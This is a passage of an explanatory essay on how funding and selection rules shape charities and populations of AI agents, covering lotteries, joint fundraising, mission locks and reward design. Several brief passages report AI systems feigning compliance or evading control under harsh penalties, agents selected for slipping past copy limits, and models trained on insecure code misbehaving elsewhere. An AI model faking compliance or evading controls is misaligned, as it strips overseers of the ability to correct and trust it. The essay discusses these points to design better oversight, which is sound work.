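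Penalties can be too harsh as well as too weak. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people who restrict AI systems they judge to be self-serving. A weak penalty gives the systems little reason to comply. But if the judges make mistakes, a very strong penalty can give the systems more to gain from looking compliant or evading control than from complying. A charity that would lose all its funding after one bad audit has a similar reason to hide its problems.

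### Lotteries with a quality standard

A funder that rewards papers, clients or past income favours the organizations with the most of them. A lottery removes that advantage. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) tests whether this would be enough to protect the quality of research.

A simulation started with 100 labs, each with a false-positive rate of 5% and enough money for ten studies. In each round, every lab with money ran a study, and then ten labs applied for one grant, which could fund 10 to 85 studies. The funder chose the applicant with the most papers, the one with the lowest false-positive rate, or one at random. New labs still copied the lab with the most publications in a random group of ten.

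Random funding slowed the decline in quality, but the labs ended up no better than when the funder rewarded publications. The lottery favoured neither careful nor careless labs, but the copying of prolific labs still favoured careless work. Choosing the most rigorous applicant kept quality high when grants were small.

A real funder can't rank labs by their true false-positive rates, so the more useful test was a lottery that excluded labs above a certain rate. In many cases, even a lenient cutoff, which excluded only labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more, reduced the share of false findings among publications by 60% compared with a plain lottery or funding based on publications. Reserving about a fifth of grants for the most rigorous labs and awarding the rest by lottery also helped.

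Large grants weakened these rules. A lab that won money for 85 studies could publish for a long time before the funder tested it again, and new labs copied the most prolific of these early winners. Small, repeated grants let funders check more often, but they create more paperwork and make it harder for an organization to plan.

The benefits would probably be smaller in real science. Rigour doesn't slow a lab down in this model, and Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens acknowledge that the improvement would probably be smaller if it did. A funder also has to be able to recognize unacceptable work, though this takes less information than ranking every applicant. Applicants gain nothing from polishing a proposal that already passes, but they also gain nothing from improving work that is already good enough.

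Several funders already award some grants by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013, choosing among proposals that reviewers consider viable and potentially transformative. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw when reviewers can't separate applications near the cut-off, and the British Academy has used one for small grants since 2022. All three check quality first. In a survey of applicants to the New Zealand council published in 2020, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 40% for other grants. These schemes show that lotteries are practical. To learn whether a lottery changes selection, a funder would need to compare the later work of winners and losers and see whose methods other labs copied.

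### Joint fundraising

Evaluation and lotteries don't stop charities from spending money to take one another's donors. Gayle calculated that if rival nonprofits set their fundraising levels together, excess fundraising would effectively disappear, because each would take into account the donations it draws from the others. Gayle sees this as an argument for united fund drives such as United Way, an American network that raises money for many local charities at once.

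Gayle found that up to 31% of fundraising spending in a year was excess, so ending the excess would save a much smaller share of donations. A united drive with no rivals might also make too few appeals and miss people who would have been glad to give.

A united charity also gives donors less variety. Rose-Ackerman's model includes donors who care about a charity's outlook, and they may give less if a united charity chooses for them. Mungan and Yörük (2009), in *Fundraising and optimal policy rules*, represent these outlooks as points on a circle. Each donor gives a fixed amount to the charity that seems closest to their own outlook among those that ask. In this model, a single charity is not the best arrangement if setting up charities and fundraising are cheap enough.

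They propose that a regulator limit the number of charities and then tax fundraising. Suppose a donor midway between two charities will give $10, and a letter costs $2. Each charity expects to win the donor half the time, so both write, and $6 is left after costs. One letter would have left $8. A tax that raised the price of a letter just above $5 would make the second letter unprofitable, and the regulator could return the tax to the charities. The model assumes the gift is fixed, so it excludes cases in which a second appeal persuades the donor to give more. If appeals bring in new money, the tax could reduce the amount available for the mission.

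Another proposal, by Marc Bilodeau and Al Slivinski, is for a united charity to promise to spend each gift on the cause the donor names. This protects variety, but it would give member charities a reason to spend money campaigning for gifts to their own causes, which the united drive was meant to prevent.

Voluntary agreements to limit fundraising are hard to maintain. Krasteva and Yildirim cite Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, in *Brothers in Alms?*, for the finding that coordination can overcome wasteful fundraising, but add that it is often difficult among voluntary organizations. The earlier example of five charities competing for a fixed pool of donations shows one reason. In open competition, fundraising cut their combined output to 56% of what it could be. If they all agree to spend only 5% of their time on fundraising, the total rises to 95%. But if one then breaks the agreement and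 spends 29%, it wins 59% of the donations and more than doubles its own output, while the other four each achieve less than they did in open competition.

A funder could enforce the agreement by giving grants only to charities that keep to it. The funder would need to watch for fundraising under another name, such as an "awareness campaign" that ends with a request for money.

### How a grant changes the rival

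A grant can affect charities that don't receive it. *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations* (Hagen and Rattsø, 2024) models two charities whose managers divide their time between raising money and supervising services. When one receives a government grant, it fundraises less. The other then attracts donors more easily and always delivers more services. It may also fundraise harder, particularly if its own grant exceeds its fixed costs. This extra fundraising takes donors from the first charity, so the first charity's grant may add less to its services than the government expected.

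A funder that compares the two charities afterwards would underestimate the effect of its grant, because the rival has improved too. Total output across both charities is a better measure.

Matching grants, which add to each private donation, reduce a charity's fundraising in Hagen and Rattsø's model when they are its only grants, because they give the charity more money and so more reason to supervise it. They encourage fundraising only when the charity also has a general grant that more than covers its fixed costs. But matching grants may have an advantage where donors know little about a charity. Krasteva and Yildirim (2013), in *(Un)Informed Charitable Giving*, found that a matching grant encourages donors to learn whether they value a charity, while a direct grant discourages them.

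### Mission locks

Better funding rules may not help if the leaders of a successful organization decide to pursue a different goal. A *mission lock* is a legal or governance rule that stops an organization from sacrificing its mission for growth. Its strength depends on who can enforce it and whether the people it restrains can replace the enforcer.

Nonprofit law forbids an organization to distribute its profits to owners. Hagen and Rattsø describe the usual argument for this rule, which comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. Donors to distant causes can't see what their money buys, so they have more reason to trust an organization whose owners can't pocket it. Managers can still spend too much on their own comfort, but they value a dollar of perks less than a dollar in cash, so they have less reason to divert money than a business owner would.

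The rule doesn't prevent growth for its own sake. Northside's director could build a handsome headquarters without distributing any profit, and Southside could spend ever more on appeals. In the United States, state attorneys general are the main enforcers of charity law, and donors usually can't sue over how a charity spends their gifts. An evaluator should therefore treat nonprofit status as protection against theft by owners and use other safeguards against drift.

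A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom than obligation to put the mission first. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders, and not the intended beneficiaries, can sue over how directors weigh profit against the public benefit. They generally need to hold 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. The people who can enforce the directors' duty are therefore the ones most likely to gain from a breach. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status, by a simple majority unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. The law does protect directors who turn down a profitable but harmful deal, which helps when they want to keep the mission and investors are pressing them to abandon it.

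A third approach makes a separate board responsible for protecting the mission and lets its members choose their own successors. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker known for political campaigns, has tested this arrangement. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the companies agreed that an independent board would protect the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

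The arrangement survived for two decades with few public disputes. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued the sales. The board sued, a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled in 2022. The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped Ben & Jerry's from speaking about Gaza. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence. That December its new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited board members' terms to nine years, which made the chair ineligible to stay.

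The board had authority over the mission, but the parent company controlled the assets and the chief executive. The board could object to a sale but had to persuade a court to stop it. The trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors has more direct power, because those directors help run the company.

Over time, a stronger board might replace the founders' mission with its own causes, because directors who choose their successors don't have to answer to staff, customers or owners and don't bear the consequences of their decisions. People who disagreed with the 2021 decision could argue that this had already happened, since the founders' social mission did not specify a position on Israeli settlements.

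The best defence of a mission board that owners cannot replace at will is that they could ignore one they could replace. Unilever accepted the terms when it bought the company and could offer a lower price because of them. Founders who sell on such terms accept less money to keep a promise, and buyers who dislike the terms can decline to buy. This defence is persuasive for decisions the original agreement clearly covers, but weaker for questions neither side foresaw.

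Founders can reduce the risk by writing down which decisions the board controls, setting term limits from the start, and letting an outside body appoint some board members. They should also give the board a veto over the sale of any assets that the mission needs. A funder can create a narrower lock with a grant agreement. For example, a funder that pays for Northside's kitchen can keep the right to reclaim the money if the kitchen stops serving housebound people.

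None of this shows how often locks work. Lévesque argues that AI companies with very different structures have all followed the market, but there are too few of them to isolate the effect of structure. A better test would compare many organizations, with and without locks, that received similar offers to trade the mission for money.

### Rules for populations of AI agents

People who run populations of AI agents can change the selection rule directly. The simplest remedy is to pay for the mission trait itself, as the accuracy market did when it fined wrong answers. Lo and Zhao's model gives the payment needed if the operator sometimes misjudges agents.

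Suppose careful agents give up a fraction *c* of their normal earnings to do better work. The operator pays a bonus *B*, also measured as a fraction of normal earnings. It pays careful agents with probability *s* and careless ones with probability 1 − s. The bonus fully covers the cost of care when

(2s − 1)·B ≥ c

If being careful costs an agent 10% of its normal earnings and the operator never makes mistakes, a 10% bonus is enough to offset the cost. If the operator judges 75% of agents correctly, the bonus has to be 20%. At 55% accuracy it has to equal the agent's normal earnings, and at 50% no bonus works. The same arithmetic applies to a funder that rewards careful charities, so improving its evaluations can cost less than paying larger rewards.

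An operator can also favour careful agents when it restores a population after a shared failure, such as an outage that stops every agent using the same model. Lo and Zhao found that this can support some good behaviour even without a bonus, because lines of agents that include careful members recover better. But rare failures provide little incentive for care. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and care costs 10%, selection will favour careful behaviour at most 20% of the time. That share is lower if the operator makes mistakes or the agents can restore themselves.

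Costs need a different rule, because charging for every token can favour agents that do poor work cheaply. Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, used a program that repeatedly writes new agents and keeps the ones that score best. It did not penalize spending below a target. Above the target, the penalty rose steadily. In a batch of *n* tasks, the score was

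S = (100/n)·[Σq − max(0, (average cost − target)/λ)]

Here *q* is the quality of each answer, from 0 to 1, and λ is the average overspend per task that counts as much as one wrong answer. If the target is 10 cents a task and λ is 1 cent, an agent that spends an average of 12 cents a task over 20 tasks loses as many points as it would for two wrong answers. Spending 3 cents a task earns no more points than spending 9, so selection doesn't directly favour agents that sacrifice accuracy for further savings.

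On a public test of data-science programming, one of the resulting agents solved 87.3% of problems at 5.4 cents each, while the best rival solved 84.9% at 24.7 cents each. This is encouraging evidence for a spending allowance, but Borthwick did not compare the allowance with a charge on every token under otherwise equal conditions.

Agents can also pay one another. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the chance to act and go bankrupt if they regularly bid more than their work earns. The paper proves that bids then move towards the value of the best available specialist. But the proof assumes stable payoffs, and this movement in bids helps the mission only if those payoffs reflect mission output.

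Whatever an operator rewards, it also needs to test traits that its payment rule doesn't cover. One of Borthwick's cheapest agents made only two calls to a language model for each question and did the rest with search tools, which were free. That was sensible under the rules, but a company that pays for searches might receive a large bill if it used this agent. Other traits that accompany the rewarded one are harder to predict. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research in which models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated tasks.

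A neutral population will reveal some of these correlations in advance. Once the market opens, the operator can mix in hidden test questions with known answers and leave the results out of the payment rule. If the scores that determine payment rise while results on the hidden questions fall, the operator should stop copying and change the rule. It should then write new hidden questions, because using the old ones to choose a rule makes them part of the selection.

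Limits on copying are another safeguard. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model changes. They also propose giving agents a signature that the developer can revoke, and barring them from deploying themselves without supervision or acquiring their own cloud computing. An earlier proposal, in *Robot Evolution*, would let robots reproduce only in a central facility, where people could test each new robot, limit the number and shut the process down.

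These limits slow useful improvement and concentrate power in whoever controls the facility. They can also select for agents that evade them. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* compares AI systems that slip past controls to bacteria that survive antibiotics. If a limit stops 99% of unauthorized copies, those that remain may all descend from agents that can avoid it. An operator that finds one should therefore shut down its whole lineage, fix the gap it used, and check other agents for the same ability. Lo and Zhao add that good behaviour produced by controls may fade once they end, so payment still has to favour it.

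### One funder and ten grantees

A foundation gives $1 million a year to ten charities that deliver meals. Until three years ago, it gave each of them $100,000. It then began giving more to charities that raised more from the public, believing that popular charities were probably good ones. An evaluator now finds that four careful charities produce 90 cents' worth of useful meals per dollar, three average ones produce 70 cents' worth, and three weak ones produce 50 cents' worth. None of the charities has changed its conduct. The careful charities now receive $55,000 each, the average ones $100,000 and the weak ones $160,000.

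The foundation's money used to buy $720,000 worth of useful meals a year and now buys $648,000 worth. The entire fall comes from selection caused by the foundation's rule. The foundation could stop the damage by returning to equal grants, or do better by using a quality standard. The table assumes that the foundation spends $30,000 of its budget on evaluation and that each charity's results stay the same as its grant changes.

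| Rule | Useful meals per year |
|---|---|
| Reward donations raised | $648,000 |
| Equal grants, or a plain lottery on average | $720,000 |
| Equal grants to charities that pass, with one in five judged wrongly | about $760,000 |
| Equal grants to charities that pass, with no mistakes | $790,000 |

The foundation should choose the quality standard. Even if one judgement in five were wrong, evaluation would be worth paying up to about $80,000 a year for. Giving everything to the top scorer would in theory make evaluation worth more, up to $873,000, but one charity probably couldn't expand tenfold at the same unit cost, and a single mistake could waste the whole budget.

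If all seven good charities pass, each can receive about $139,000. The foundation needs a lottery only if that is too little to run a kitchen. It could then draw five names for grants of $194,000 each, which would also allow a fair comparison between winners and losers. As Hagen and Rattsø's model predicts, the losers might pick up donors whom the winners no longer pursue, so the foundation should also track meals across all the charities.

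Each year, auditors should visit clients of two randomly chosen charities and ask the charities for small improvements before threatening to withdraw money. The foundation should postpone a joint fund drive, because it would make it harder for donors to choose a charity they like. Ending the foundation's reward for fundraising costs nothing and may remove much of the excess. A mission lock wouldn't address the cause, because the charities' leaders haven't changed course. However, any grant that pays for a building should come with a right to reclaim the money.

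After two years, the evaluator should apply the Price equation again, using a new sample of clients. If selection has become positive but internal change is negative, money is moving towards better charities while their work gets worse. The charities may be neglecting whatever the standard leaves out. The foundation should then change the standard before it raises the grants.
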